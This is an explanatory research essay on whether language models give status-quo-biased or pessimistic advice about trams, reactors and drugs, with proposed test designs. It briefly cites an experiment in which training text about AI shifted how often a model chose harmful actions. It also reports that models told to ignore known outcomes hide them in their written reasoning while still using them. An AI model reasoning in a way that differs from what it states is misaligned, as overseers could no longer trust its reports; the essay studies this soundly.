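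On six questions about preferences like these, larger and newer models answered more like people, even as their answers about probability became more rational. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of the six, while the older Claude 2 gave it to only one. Such a model might agree with the council's estimate of the tram's chances and still change its recommendation when the same figures appear as losses instead of gains.

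## Whether the lean comes from training text or later training

People often say that a language model gets its biases from its training text. If this is true of its advice on trams, a model trained on less text about failed lines and more about working ones would give different advice. To test this directly, researchers could train two models that differ only in their text about rail, give them the same post-training, and ask them the same questions. If their advice differed by more than chance would explain, the difference in text would be the cause.

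Most of the available evidence is indirect. A model may share a bias with people because it learned the bias in later training, and a bias may be strongest on subjects with skewed coverage for reasons unrelated to the coverage. No published experiment seems to have altered training text about infrastructure and then measured a model's advice on what to build, but two have altered training text about other subjects.

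### Experiments that change the training text

In their experiment on text about AI, Tice and colleagues added invented documents and also trained one model on text with most discussion of AI removed. This second comparison is closer to the tram question than the ones described earlier. The model chose the harmful action in 31% of test scenarios, compared with 45% for a model trained on the ordinary text. On a second set of questions, drawn from textbooks, the figures were 22% and 40%.

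The ordinary text ranges from science fiction to research on dangerous AI behaviour. Most of it was not written to influence a model, but the text still changed what the model chose. Removing stories about failed trams would be the same kind of experiment. However, the filter also removed neutral and favourable discussion of AI, so the result doesn't show that the negative text was responsible. Each question had only two options, so 45% is close to chance, and a small model with no strong preference may be easier to shift than a current one.

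The second experiment concerns political opinions. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, gave an older open-weight model, Llama 2 13B, extra pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- news articles that the Chinese government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the first set by topic and date
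- a random sample of Chinese web pages

The researchers then applied standard post-training in English. All three sets made the model's answers to questions in Chinese more favourable to China's government, but the scripted news had the largest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave more favourable answers than the original almost 80% of the time. When the question was whether China is an autocracy, the original model's answer was yes. The answer after training on unscripted news was that China is a hybrid, and after training on scripted news it was no.

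The two sets of news covered similar events, so the difference probably comes from how the articles were written. Models trained on two sets of articles about the same rail lines might likewise assess rail differently if one set focused on the overruns.

The size of the effect may not carry over to current models. Llama 2 was trained on relatively little Chinese text, so there was little to offset the new articles, whereas a current model has been trained on a great deal of English text about transport. The articles were also added at the end of pretraining, where they may have more influence. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of their good-behaviour documents by adding them only in the last tenth of pretraining.

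Waight and colleagues also found text from state media in real training data. In a widely used open collection, 1.64% of the Chinese documents shared long passages with state media, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12% of those documents came from known government or news sites, so the text had spread mostly through copying. When the researchers gave commercial models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media, the models completed between 3% and 10% of the phrases, which suggests they had learned from the same material. A report on a failed tram could spread the same way, and a count of newspaper articles would then miss most of the copies.

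These two experiments show that a model can absorb a slant from its training text, but they provide less evidence about whether the slant affects the practical advice it gives.

### Swapping the later training

Another way to separate the two stages is to keep the pretrained models and swap their later training. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on the example answers that developers had used for the other. They measured 32 biases, including status quo bias, mostly with Malberg and colleagues' test cases.

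Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models trained on the same example answers. The pattern held for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining, rather than the example answers, is the main source of the biases.

The numbers support a weaker claim. The researchers treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measured the average distance between models:

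| Models grouped by | Distance within a group | Distance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| Example answers | 1.24 | 1.28 |
| Chance | 1.25 | 1.27 |

Pretraining matters more than the example answers, but models with the same pretraining still differed from each other almost as much as from models with different pretraining. Some of the remaining difference is due to chance, since some biases rose from near zero to much higher when the researchers repeated the same training with a different random seed. Anyone who trains one model with tram stories and one without could mistake this random variation for an effect of the stories.

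OLMo and T5 also differ in their internal design, so "pretraining" here includes more than the training text. The later training used only example answers, not the ratings and rewards that developers of commercial chatbots also use. The result is therefore compatible with Cheung and colleagues' finding that omission bias in Llama 3.1 appeared only in the version fine-tuned as a chatbot. The result also describes a pattern across many biases, and status quo bias could be an exception.

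### Missing news about Chinese companies

Finance offers a natural comparison because American and Chinese media cover the same companies very differently. Cao, Wang and Yi (2026), in *When LLMs Go Abroad*, asked ChatGPT 4.1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 to forecast share prices and earnings six months ahead for nearly 5,000 companies listed in China.

ChatGPT's price forecasts were higher than the other model's by an average of 2.4 yuan a share, about 12.5% of the average price, and its errors were larger. It was most optimistic about companies whose bad news had appeared in Chinese outlets but not in American ones. For companies whose good news was missing from American outlets, ChatGPT was the more pessimistic model.

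We would expect this pattern if skewed coverage distorts a model's estimates. A tram that runs on time for 20 years produces little news, so a model could be missing good news about trams, much as ChatGPT was missing it about some Chinese companies.

Cao and colleagues then put summaries of two years of Chinese news about each company into the prompt, and the difference between the models disappeared. They also asked about invented companies with Chinese-sounding names and found no difference, which is evidence against the idea that post-training taught a general attitude to Chinese companies. If the same is true of trams, adding a fair set of past results to the councillor's question should remove much of the pessimism.

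The study is still not the direct test, because the researchers did not change the training text. Two companies built these models in different ways. A business that American newspapers ignore may also be harder to forecast for other reasons, although the researchers controlled for size, profitability and several other factors. The study also measured forecasts, not recommendations to buy or sell.

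### Copying a document in the prompt

A much-cited worry is that research on human biases might make models biased. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested this by describing human choices to GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 and asking the models to make similar choices.

In one study, the prompt said that two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, were worth exactly the same but that people preferred one of them. The models could take a sure payment or a lottery that paid 10 units of one currency or the other. When the sure payment was also 10 units, so taking it lost nothing, the models took it only if it was in the popular currency in 37.5% of runs. When the sure payment was 5 units, so taking it halved the expected winnings, they still did this in 17% of runs.

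The models followed people's choices even when those choices gave no evidence that one currency was worth more. In a second study, the prompt said that people had picked 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, which anyone would do if the currencies were equal. The effect was about as large as before.

The remaining studies concern loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Researchers measure it with a coefficient that is 1 when the two count equally and 2 when a loss counts double. GPT-4o's coefficient was 1.09 without a paper. It rose to 1.79 after the model received the abstract of a review that put people's average at 1.96, although the review presents loss aversion as a bias. With a different review, co-written by Yechiam, that put people's average at 1.07, GPT-4o's coefficient was 1.04. Qwen's coefficient differed much less between the two reviews, at 1.17 with the first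 and 1.05 with the second.

A change of this size could easily reverse a recommendation. Under the earlier decision rule, a tram with even odds is worth 25 and the buses are worth 20. Multiplying the loss from a failed tram by 1.09 lowers the tram's value to 23, which is still more than the buses. Multiplying it by 1.79 lowers the tram's value to 9, which makes the buses the better choice.

These studies didn't retrain any models, so they can't show that a model inherits biases from research papers. A document in the prompt affects one conversation, where it may be the only evidence on the subject. In training, it is one of a vast number of documents that each make a tiny, lasting change to the model's parameters. A model might follow a paper closely when it is in the prompt but be almost unaffected by the same paper in training. It might also have absorbed a claim from thousands of training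 documents, none of which appears in the prompt.

The prompt for the reviews also included an instruction to answer using only the information provided. A model that followed it would have had little information to use except how people behave, so the models may have copied people partly because they were following the instruction. The two currency studies did not include this instruction, so they are better evidence that models copy people.

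The results matter for models that search the web. When the prompt described an experiment in which people were loss-averse, the models copied that loss aversion as readily when the experiment had 43 participants as when it had 10,583. A model that treated transport research the same way would give a report on five failed trams as much weight as a database of several hundred rail projects. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) also treats search and training as separate routes by which state media can influence a model's answers. It reports that retrieving articles aimed at foreign readers widens the differences between a model's answers in different languages.

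Having GPT-4o decide on all the lotteries together instead of one at a time is a fairly simple partial remedy. When Yechiam and Tarabeih did this, the model copied people only where doing so cost nothing.

### Well-known brands and shares

In Chu and Hou's skincare trials, the models always chose the real brand when the products were otherwise identical, but chose it less than 5% of the time when an invented brand had clearly better ratings, price and reviews. Across 14,395 trials, those product details explained 82% of the variation in how the models ranked the products, and the brand explained 1.2%. The results were similar for batteries and USB cables.

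The 1.2% depends on how widely the researchers varied the other details, so it would be higher in a market where products are nearly the same. The more useful finding is that the brand mattered most for products of middling quality, so it worked mainly as a tie-breaker.

Any preference for the real name must come from training, since the prompts described the products identically. The preference may also be reasonable, because a brand that has sold moisturiser for years has a record outside the prompt and an invented one doesn't. The experiments don't show whether the models prefer the name because it appeared often in training or because people wrote good things about it.

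A claim in a brand's description could also easily outweigh familiarity. Adding a made-up clinical trial to an invented brand's description raised its win rate from about 4% to 73%. If advice on infrastructure works similarly, a promoter's confident claims about a new tram could outweigh any advantage the buses get from being familiar.

Investment advice shows a stronger concentration. Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, asked seven models for advice in thousands of scenarios with varying budgets, risk tolerances and market conditions. All seven models placed Microsoft among their top three shares by amount invested, and six placed Apple in their top two. Qwen-Plus put 32% of the money it allocated to shares into Apple. Prompts that asked for fairness or step-by-step reasoning barely reduced the bias on average.

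Zhi and colleagues suggest that the cause may be training data that overrepresents famous companies. They didn't test this by counting or changing the training text, and one of their results fits the explanation poorly. Llama 3.1 showed no preference for Apple, although it very probably learned from plenty of text about the company.

The concentration is also hard to judge without a better standard than equal shares. The researchers used the Gini index, which is 0 when every product gets an equal share and close to 1 when a few get nearly everything, and the average was about 0.93. Equal shares would be strange advice, since a fund that tracks the American market also puts far more into Apple and Microsoft than into most companies. But it puts in nowhere near 32%, so at least some of the concentration looks excessive.

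### Why models recommend AI so often

Models readily suggest modern AI even though it is new, so they don't simply favour whatever is established. For *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 17 models for top-five lists on four subjects, without mentioning AI. The table shows how often AI appeared on the lists.

| Subject | Commercial models | Open-weight models |
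|---|---|---|
| What to study | 99% | 96% |
| Start-up ideas | 100% | 93% |
| Where to work | 84% | 60% |
| What to invest in | 70% | 52% |

When commercial models included AI, they nearly always put it first or second. Much of this could be sensible advice, especially since the prompts were about what was best "right now" or most promising "at present".

A second experiment compared the models' salary estimates with recorded salaries for 2,000 jobs from American visa records. Half the jobs had AI in the title, and the researchers matched them with the other half by occupation, place and industry. Commercial models overestimated salaries by about 10 percentage points more for the AI jobs than for the other jobs, and open-weight models by about 4 points more. Part of this gap may arise because visa records generally list wages and leave out shares and bonuses, which could be larger in AI jobs.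 But the result suggests that the models favor AI more than the facts justify.

People write about AI constantly, which seems to explain the lean better than incumbency does. In a third experiment, Trabelsi and colleagues compared how 12 open-weight models internally represent academic subjects with how they represent phrases such as "the leading academic discipline". AI was the closest match on average, even for "the most disappointing academic discipline". This fits a model that links AI with any talk about academic subjects, good or bad, though closeness is only a rough guide to what a model will recommend. Trabelsi and colleagues do not settle on a cause, and note that post-training may have rewarded answers that present AI as a safe, modern choice.

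The findings in this section don't all point to the amount of coverage, however.

| Finding | Preference for what is established | Amount of coverage | Tone of coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known skincare brands beat invented ones | Fits | Fits | Fits if reviews are good |
| Apple and Microsoft dominate share advice | Fits | Fits, except for Llama and Apple | Fits if coverage is good |
| AI tops open-ended lists | Doesn't fit | Fits | Unclear, since coverage is mixed |
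| ChatGPT favours companies whose bad news it missed | Doesn't explain it | Doesn't explain the reversal | Fits |
| Scripted news shifts opinions more than other news on the same topics | Doesn't explain it | Doesn't explain it | Fits |

These results could all hold if the amount of coverage affects which options a model mentions, while the tone affects how it rates an option already under discussion. The AI lists were open-ended, whereas the last two findings came from questions about a named company or government. If this is right, a model asked how Edinburgh could improve its transport might readily suggest trams, because so much has been written about them, but rate them poorly when asked to compare them with buses. Nobody seems to have tested this.

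### Caution taught in post-training

Developers train assistants to avoid harm, and that could make them wary of big projects whatever the training text contains. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, tested this idea by fine-tuning copies of one model, Mistral 7B, to be harmless, helpful, honest or all three. This controlled change to later training is the counterpart of the experiments on training text.

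The original model mostly described itself as risk-neutral, while the copy trained on all three qualities gave risk-averse answers 98% of the time. The copy also put less money into a risky bet, and less into American shares when the alternative was government bonds. Telling it to love risk did not easily reverse this.

The bet is a poor test of bad advice because it offered even odds of doubling the stake or losing it, so refusing it loses nothing on average. In a more realistic task, the models predicted from company earnings calls whether firms would invest more. The average score was 0.124 for the original model, 0.050 for the harmless version and 0.001 for the version with all three qualities. Training on any one quality made the scores better at predicting what firms went on to spend. With all three, the scores no longer predicted spending reliably, so that model may have stopped distinguishing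 between companies rather than become a consistently cautious forecaster.

Mistral 7B is small and very old, and commercial developers use far more varied training, but newer work confirms that later training can change a model's attitude to risk. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that training recent Qwen and Gemma models on written descriptions of a character changed their attitudes to risk much more than the comparison methods did. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) reports that further training on multiple-choice questions about financial and business risks also changed models' attitudes to risk.

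Risk aversion could look like status quo bias. A risk-averse model would advise a city with buses against building a tram, because the project might go over budget. It would advise a city with trams to keep them, because they are already built and their performance is known. The two tendencies would lead to different advice when the existing option is the risky one. If a city's tram bridges might soon need replacing at an unknown price, a risk-averse model would lean towards buses, while a model with status quo bias would advise keeping the trams.

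Post-training doesn't always make models more cautious. OptimismBench found that it reduced the gap between success and failure estimates in Qwen models and increased it in Llama models. *Whose Norms?* (2026) describes a similar split over whether people should follow social norms or their own preferences. Instruction tuning, which is training on example requests and answers, moved Llama towards personal preference and DeepSeek and Mistral towards social norms.

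If post-training were the main cause of the lean in the Waterloo policy dilemmas, one might expect chatbots from different companies to vary a lot. According to the university's account, they responded similarly, which slightly favours a shared source such as web text. The inference is shaky because companies copy one another's training methods, and if they all rewarded the same habit, their chatbots would also respond similarly.

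## How to test for the bias in energy, medicine and infrastructure

Nobody has run the design proposed below, which has three tests. The first uses a set of prompts to measure what kind of bias a model has. The second compares a model's advice with the results of past decisions, and the third changes a model's training text. Only the third could show that stories of failed projects cause biased advice.

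### Five things to vary

Every prompt asks for advice on a choice between two options. These are starting cases, one for each field:

- Energy: a region's main power station closes in 2032, and the region must replace it with a reactor or a gas plant.
- Medicine: a patient started a drug yesterday and can stay on it or switch. One drug is the current standard and the other is newer.
- Infrastructure: a city must rebuild a worn-out transport corridor as a rail line or a wider road.

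The prompts vary five things independently.

| What varies | Versions |
|---|---|
| Option in place | The reactor, newer drug or rail line; or the gas plant, standard drug or road |
| True base rate | Given; not given |
| Project or treatment history | A failure; a success; none |
| Meaning of "yes" | Change; no change |
| Field | Energy; medicine; infrastructure |

That makes 24 versions of each case, or 72 prompts. Comparing the answers to any two prompts that differ in only one respect shows the effect of that difference.

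One case per field would be far too few for a real study. Cho and Koshiyama found that the scenario accounted for 24% of the variation in their optimism scores and the subject area for only 4%, so a result for one railway might not hold for the next. Forty cases per field would require 2,880 prompts, and adding cases would be more useful than repeating prompts. *OMIT the Action* used 218 pairs of scenarios and estimated one model's omission bias at 30%, with a 95% interval of 24% to 36%. With 120 pairs, the interval would be about 23% to 39%.

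The failure and success stories should match in length and detail. If the prompt includes a base rate, it should also state that the rate already counts the project in the story. The story then gives the model no reason to change its estimate, and any change counts the project twice. Without a base rate, a single story is weak evidence, so a small change is reasonable.

If some prompts ask whether to replace the railway and others ask whether to keep it, any habit of answering "no" roughly cancels out. Researchers should also ask for a written recommendation, which the habit seems to affect less.

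The prompt needs to include how the current option became the current one. In Jhang's experiment this happened by chance, so the label carried no information. In the power station example, the region could have acquired the station when a boundary moved. A second set of prompts could leave this history out, as real questions do, to show how much more the label matters without it.

Jhang's study includes other useful safeguards. Jhang published the hypotheses and the smallest effect of interest before the main data collection. Jhang also checked that informed advice moved the answers by at least 5 percentage points, since a model that ignores relevant advice may not be using the prompt at all. Missing answers were replaced with the least favourable possible values. In another experiment in the study, a single missing item out of 90 turned a positive result into an inconclusive one.

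To separate status quo bias from omission bias, a smaller set of prompts should reverse the default, as in the example of the lapsing bus contracts.

### Keeping switching costs, irreversibility and risk equal

The starting cases are meant to make switching costs equal. The old power station closes whatever the region decides, so both options involve building a new plant. The patient has taken only one dose, which is too little to show whether the drug works. The city has to clear the corridor before building either a railway or a road.

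A model may still factor in costs that the prompt leaves out. For example, a region with a reactor already has nuclear engineers and inspectors. The tester can state in the prompt that both options have trained staff, but the model might not take this into account.

Researchers can check whether a model accounts for switching costs by changing the cost stated in the prompt. Suppose a model recommends change only when the new option is better by at least £15 million a year, even though switching is free. If the prompt adds a switching cost of £10 million a year, that threshold should rise to £25 million. If it stays at £15 million, the model is ignoring the stated cost, and its answer when switching was free is also hard to interpret.

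To make the options equally easy to reverse, the prompts should state that both plants have the same lifetime and cancellation charge, and that the patient can change drugs again at any time. They should also state that the decision is due today and that further study would not help, so that waiting has no value.

Tests should separate risk aversion from status quo bias, because the two can look alike. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that most models were close to risk-neutral, but Anthropic's Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in 6 of 14 scenarios. Since a model's attitude to risk can vary this much between tasks, its score on another test won't show how it treats decisions about power stations. Tests in each field should therefore include cases where the current option is riskier than the alternative but has the same expected value.

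### Measuring the bias

There are four measures:

- the gap between frames, which is how much more often a model recommends an option when it is already in place
- the share of pairs in which the model recommends inaction both times
- the extra benefit it demands before recommending change
- the error in its forecasts, calculated separately for the new option and the current one

The invented data below illustrate the first three. They cover eight pairs of prompts about the transport corridor, with no switching costs. The first column shows how much more the railway is worth than the road, in millions of pounds a year.

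| Railway's advantage | Advice when the road is in place | Advice when the railway is in place |
|---|---|---|
| −40 | Road | Road |
| −30 | Road | Road |
| −20 | Road | Road |
| −10 | Road | Railway |
| 10 | Road | Railway |
| 20 | Road | Railway |
| 30 | Railway | Railway |
| 40 | Railway | Railway |

The model recommends the railway in 5 of 8 cases when the railway already exists and in 2 of 8 when the road does. The gap is 37.5 percentage points (62.5% − 25%). An adviser who relied only on the figures would have a gap of zero.

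The model recommends inaction both times in 3 of the 8 pairs, which is also 37.5%. The two measures match here because the model never recommends change both times. In general,

gap = share with inaction both times − share with change both times

If a model recommends inaction both times in 30% of pairs and change both times in another 30%, its gap is zero even though its advice is inconsistent in 60% of pairs. Researchers should therefore report both shares.

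The third measure is the most informative. When the road is in place, the model switches to the railway somewhere between an advantage of 20 and one of 30, or at about 25. When the railway is in place, the model switches to the road once the road is better by about 15. These two thresholds separate a general reluctance to change from a lean against railways:

- reluctance to change = (25 + 15) / 2 = 20
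- lean against the railway = (25 − 15) / 2 = 5

In effect, the model adds £20 million a year to whichever option is in place and another £5 million to the road. The gap between frames would not show the £5 million, which is what pessimism about one technology would produce.

The gap also depends on which cases the researchers choose. If they added eight pairs in which one option was better by £50 million or more, the model would always give the same advice on them in both frames. The gap would fall to about 19 points, but the thresholds would stay the same. The 36-point gap in the Waterloo study also depends on its choice of trade-offs, which ranged from 1% to 100%. Thresholds are easier to compare between studies, although comparing pounds with years of life requires expressing each as a share of the current option's value.

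People's choices can differ greatly depending on which option they already have. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey in which California electricity customers chose among combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it, while only 5.8% of those with less reliable service wanted to switch to it. The gap is 54 percentage points, but customers were not assigned to the two services at random, and the groups may have had different needs.

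For the fourth measure, the model estimates the chance of a bad outcome in the versions that give no base rate. Suppose it puts the chance of going more than 50% over budget at 40% for a railway and 12% for a road. The rates in Flyvbjerg's data are 27% and 10%, so the estimates are 13 and 2 percentage points too high. Researchers should ask about success and failure in separate prompts and combine the answers, because models tend to overestimate the chance of whichever outcome the prompt names. For the medical case, the base rates should come from trials of the two drugs.

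The model is biased against change if its estimates for a railway are 13 points too pessimistic only when the railway is the new option. If they are off by the same amount when the city already has a railway, the bias is against railways.

A model with accurate forecasts may still recommend change too rarely. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) fitted curves that relate the risk a model estimates in a situation to how cautiously it acts. The same method would work here, with one curve for advice on new options and another for advice on current ones. Suppose a model estimates a 27% chance of a large overrun for both a new option and the current one, and the costs and benefits are the same. If it recommends the current option much more often, the bias is in how it turns forecasts into advice.

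### The reversal test

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed another test for status quo bias. They were responding to people who argue that raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall, even if it were medically safe. Most of those people would presumably also oppose lowering it, so their position implies that today's level happens to be about right.

The reversal test applies this argument to anything that can go up or down. If somebody opposes an increase, we ask whether they would support a decrease. If they oppose both, they need to explain why the current level is better than the levels just above and below it. Bostrom and Ord reason that few levels have this property, so it would be a coincidence if the current one did. If the person has no good explanation, it is reasonable to suspect status quo bias.

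Suppose a city runs six trams an hour, and a model advises against running nine. A user can test for the bias by asking the model about running four. If it advises against that too, it should be able to give a reason why six is the right number. There might be a good one, such as a recent study of passenger demand.

Bostrom and Ord accept that there can be good reasons to keep things as they are. Switching may cost too much, as it might if the United States adopted the metric system. They suggest the same might be true of making everyone four inches taller, which would require changes to clothes, buildings and vehicles for no obvious benefit. The possible losses from a change may also outweigh the possible gains.

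The double reversal test is meant to deal with answers like these. In the original example, a poison in the water supply is about to cause mild brain damage, and a safe therapy can permanently raise intelligence by just enough to offset it. Taking the therapy seems clearly right. Years later the poison disappears, so people will become more intelligent than they were at the start unless they prevent it. Hardly anyone would want to put the poison back. Bostrom and Ord conclude there would be a strong case for the therapy even if the poison had never appeared.

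The tram version works like this:

1. The city's six trams each take an hour to complete a round trip, which gives six departures an hour.
2. Damage to a bridge slows the round trip to 90 minutes, which would cut the service to four an hour. The city hires three more trams to keep it at six.
3. Engineers repair the bridge. The nine trams can now provide nine departures an hour for the same hire cost.

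If a model supports hiring the trams in step 2 and keeping them in step 3, it has a strong reason to support hiring three trams for a city whose bridge was never damaged. If it opposes that, it may favor six an hour only because that is the current service.

### Objections to the reversal tests

Bostrom and Ord think the double reversal test already accounts for switching costs, because the person answering considers everything. That is plausible for hired trams, which cost the city money for as long as it keeps them, but wrong for a new line.

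Suppose a railway closes, apparently for good, and this makes a new tram line worth £150 million. The city builds the line for £100 million. The railway then unexpectedly reopens, so the tram line is worth only £60 million from then on. The city should keep it, because the construction money is already spent. But a city whose railway had never closed should not pay £100 million for £60 million of benefits. A model that advised the first city to build the line and later to keep it, and the second city not to build, would be right every time but fail the double test. For infrastructure, the test should use only costs that a city can stop paying.

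Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, argues that failing the reversal test is neither necessary nor sufficient for status quo bias. Nebel also thinks the bias can be rational, because there can be good reasons to protect valuable things that already exist. When Coca-Cola replaced its recipe in 1985, the new version did better in blind taste tests, but customers objected to losing the old one. Residents might feel the same about an old railway. A test prompt should rule out such attachments or count them among the benefits.

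Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that Bostrom and Ord missed another way to meet the burden of proof, and that their reversal test is useful in fewer situations than they thought.

The reversal test also has difficulties specific to language models. A model that answers "no" to everything would fail it without favoring the status quo. A model that is too pessimistic about trams would pass, because it would support cutting the service to four an hour. The choice between a reactor and a gas plant also has no middle values, although a question about nuclear power's share of a region's electricity would. Nebel suggests checking more directly whether somebody would still prefer an option after learning that it was not the status quo. A frame swap tests roughly this, so the reversal tests are best used as a quick supplement.

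### Past decisions with known outcomes

Invented cases can show that advice is inconsistent, but real outcomes give better evidence of whether it is too cautious. Researchers could take every rail and road scheme that several countries approved between 2010 and 2014, give a model each scheme's original business case, and ask for forecasts and a recommendation. They would then compare the forecasts with the results ten years after approval. Nobody can see what would have happened without the scheme, so this test measures forecast errors better than it measures the quality of the recommendations.

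Using every scheme from those years matters because the choice of questions can reveal the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends using only questions for which researchers could already confirm any possible answer. "Will the line open by 2030?" breaks this rule in a test run in 2026, because researchers can record a "yes" as soon as the line opens but usually can't record a "no" until the deadline passes. If they kept only the questions of this kind that already had answers, the test would consist mostly of successes.

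A more serious problem is that the model may remember the result. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can set aside what they know. They gave nine models 477 forecasting questions, some settled before the models' training data ended and some afterwards. The models did better on the earlier questions. Telling the models to use only knowledge from before 2023 removed only 48% of this advantage.

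The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on questions from the last three months of 2024. GPT-5.1, whose training data ended before those questions were settled, had an average Brier score of 0.204, where lower is better. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ended later, scored 0.136. On questions that were new to both models, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1, so memory is the likelier explanation for its better score on the 2024 questions.

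When told to ignore later events, models avoided mentioning them in their written reasoning in more than 98% of cases, but their forecasts still benefited from knowing what happened. The remaining advantage was larger in models trained to reason at length.

The instruction worked worst for politics, where it removed only 33% of the advantage, compared with 91% for business. Li and colleagues suggest that memory of heavily reported events is harder to suppress. This would distort a test of project advice, because the most heavily reported projects are often the ones that went wrong. A model could advise against Edinburgh's first tram from memory, which would look like well-judged caution, and the test would miss any excessive pessimism about less famous schemes.

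In Jhang's test, by contrast, the outcome of a short everyday story appeared in the prompt. When told to set it aside, four model configurations overcorrected slightly, giving the outcome a lower probability than they had before the prompt included it. Ignoring a sentence in the prompt may be easier than ignoring something learned in training, so the concern about memory remains.

Several precautions would help:

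- Turn off web search. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) checked the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 questions each and found that later information often got through, for instance because a page had been updated.
- Remove names and places, then ask the model to identify the project. If it can, leave the project out.
- Estimate how well the model has memorised each case. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes a measure of this based on the probabilities the model gives to words. If forecasts are more accurate for the cases it has memorised best, memory is probably helping.
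- Use a model whose training text stops before the decision. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes models with yearly cutoffs. In a test that used news headlines to pick shares, a version that had seen later text earned a better return for its risk, with a Sharpe ratio of 3.65 against 3.20.

The cleanest test uses a model that has never seen the projects' outcomes, but that model will probably be much weaker than the assistants people use. Testers can instead record current assistants' advice on undecided projects and wait for the outcomes. That would take years for a reactor, but only months for some drug trials.

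### Changing the training text

Researchers could test the effect of the failure record directly by training copies of one open model on different sets of project histories. The sets would all have the same number of words and the same mix of countries and project sizes.

| Copy | Extra training text |
|---|---|
| Balanced | Rail projects, of which 27% go more than 50% over budget |
| Failure-heavy | Rail projects, of which 65% do |
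| Failed roads | Road projects, of which 65% do |
| Control | Text unrelated to projects |

The 65% is the share of coverage from the earlier example, in which each failure produced five times as much text as each success. The third copy would show whether stories of failure affect only the technology they describe. If stories about roads also made the model less likely to recommend building railways, they would have biased it against change in general.

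Ideally the extra text would go into pretraining, as in the experiment by Tice and colleagues, but the researchers would then have to repeat post-training after every change. The common shortcut is to train the finished assistant on the extra text. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can damage unrelated beliefs. After such training on unrelated documents, versions of the open model Qwen3-14B put the chance that Harry Potter is real at 55% on average, up from 1%. Their preferences also became less consistent, which in this test could be mistaken for a change in the advice.

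Nutter and colleagues propose a method called grafting. The researchers train the pretrained model on the documents and add the resulting change in its parameters to the finished assistant:

grafted assistant = assistant + (pretrained model with documents − pretrained model without them)

Grafting caused less damage. The figure for Harry Potter rose to 25%, and grafting instilled the invented facts in the documents just as strongly. But it sometimes changed behaviour less. Llama-3.3-70B scored 43 out of 100 for showing the intended behaviour with grafting and 75 with the shortcut. If grafted copies gave the same advice as the original, a full training run would be needed to check whether grafting had been too weak to change it.

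OLMo-3 would be suitable because its developers have published versions from each stage of training. Nutter and colleagues found that grafting worked at every later stage, so researchers could see whether post-training weakens the effect of the failure stories. They should also train each copy several times, to allow for the random variation that Itzhak and colleagues found.

Even a clear difference would show only that failure stories can bias advice, not that the existing record already does. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test the effect of text that a model was actually trained on. Researchers choose questions on which the model shows the behaviour, find the related documents in its training data, change them, and repeat that part of the training. For railways, they could remove enough reports of failure for the share that remains to match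 the true failure rate. The difficult step is finding the right documents. In the paper's experiments on factual knowledge and gender bias, the selected documents explained only part of the behaviour.

### Results that would count against each explanation

| Explanation | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Skewed failure record | The failure-heavy and balanced copies give the same forecasts and advice after a full training run |
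| Status quo bias | The gap between frames is close to zero in recommendations, while informed advice still moves the answers |
| Omission bias | The model recommends renewing the current option when it would otherwise end |
| Familiarity | The advice stays the same when invented names replace the familiar ones and the figures don't change |
| Habit of answering "no" | The model still favours the current option when "yes" means keeping it |
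| Risk aversion | The model recommends the current option even when it is the riskier one |
| Switching costs or the value of waiting | The model still demands extra benefit when switching is free and there is nothing left to learn |

A single result won't always show which explanation is right, because more than one can be true. For example, a model could have both status quo bias and omission bias, which would partly cancel out when the current option ends unless someone acts to keep it. Measuring the size of each effect is therefore more important than showing that it exists.

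The training test could also show that only part of the proposed chain holds. If the failure-heavy copy forecasts worse results for railways but makes the same recommendations, the skew has affected its forecasts but not its advice. A skew rarely changes easy decisions, so the researchers should include many cases in which the railway and the road are almost equally good. If the recommendations change while the forecasts stay accurate, the stories have affected how the model weighs its options, and correcting its base rates would not fix the advice.
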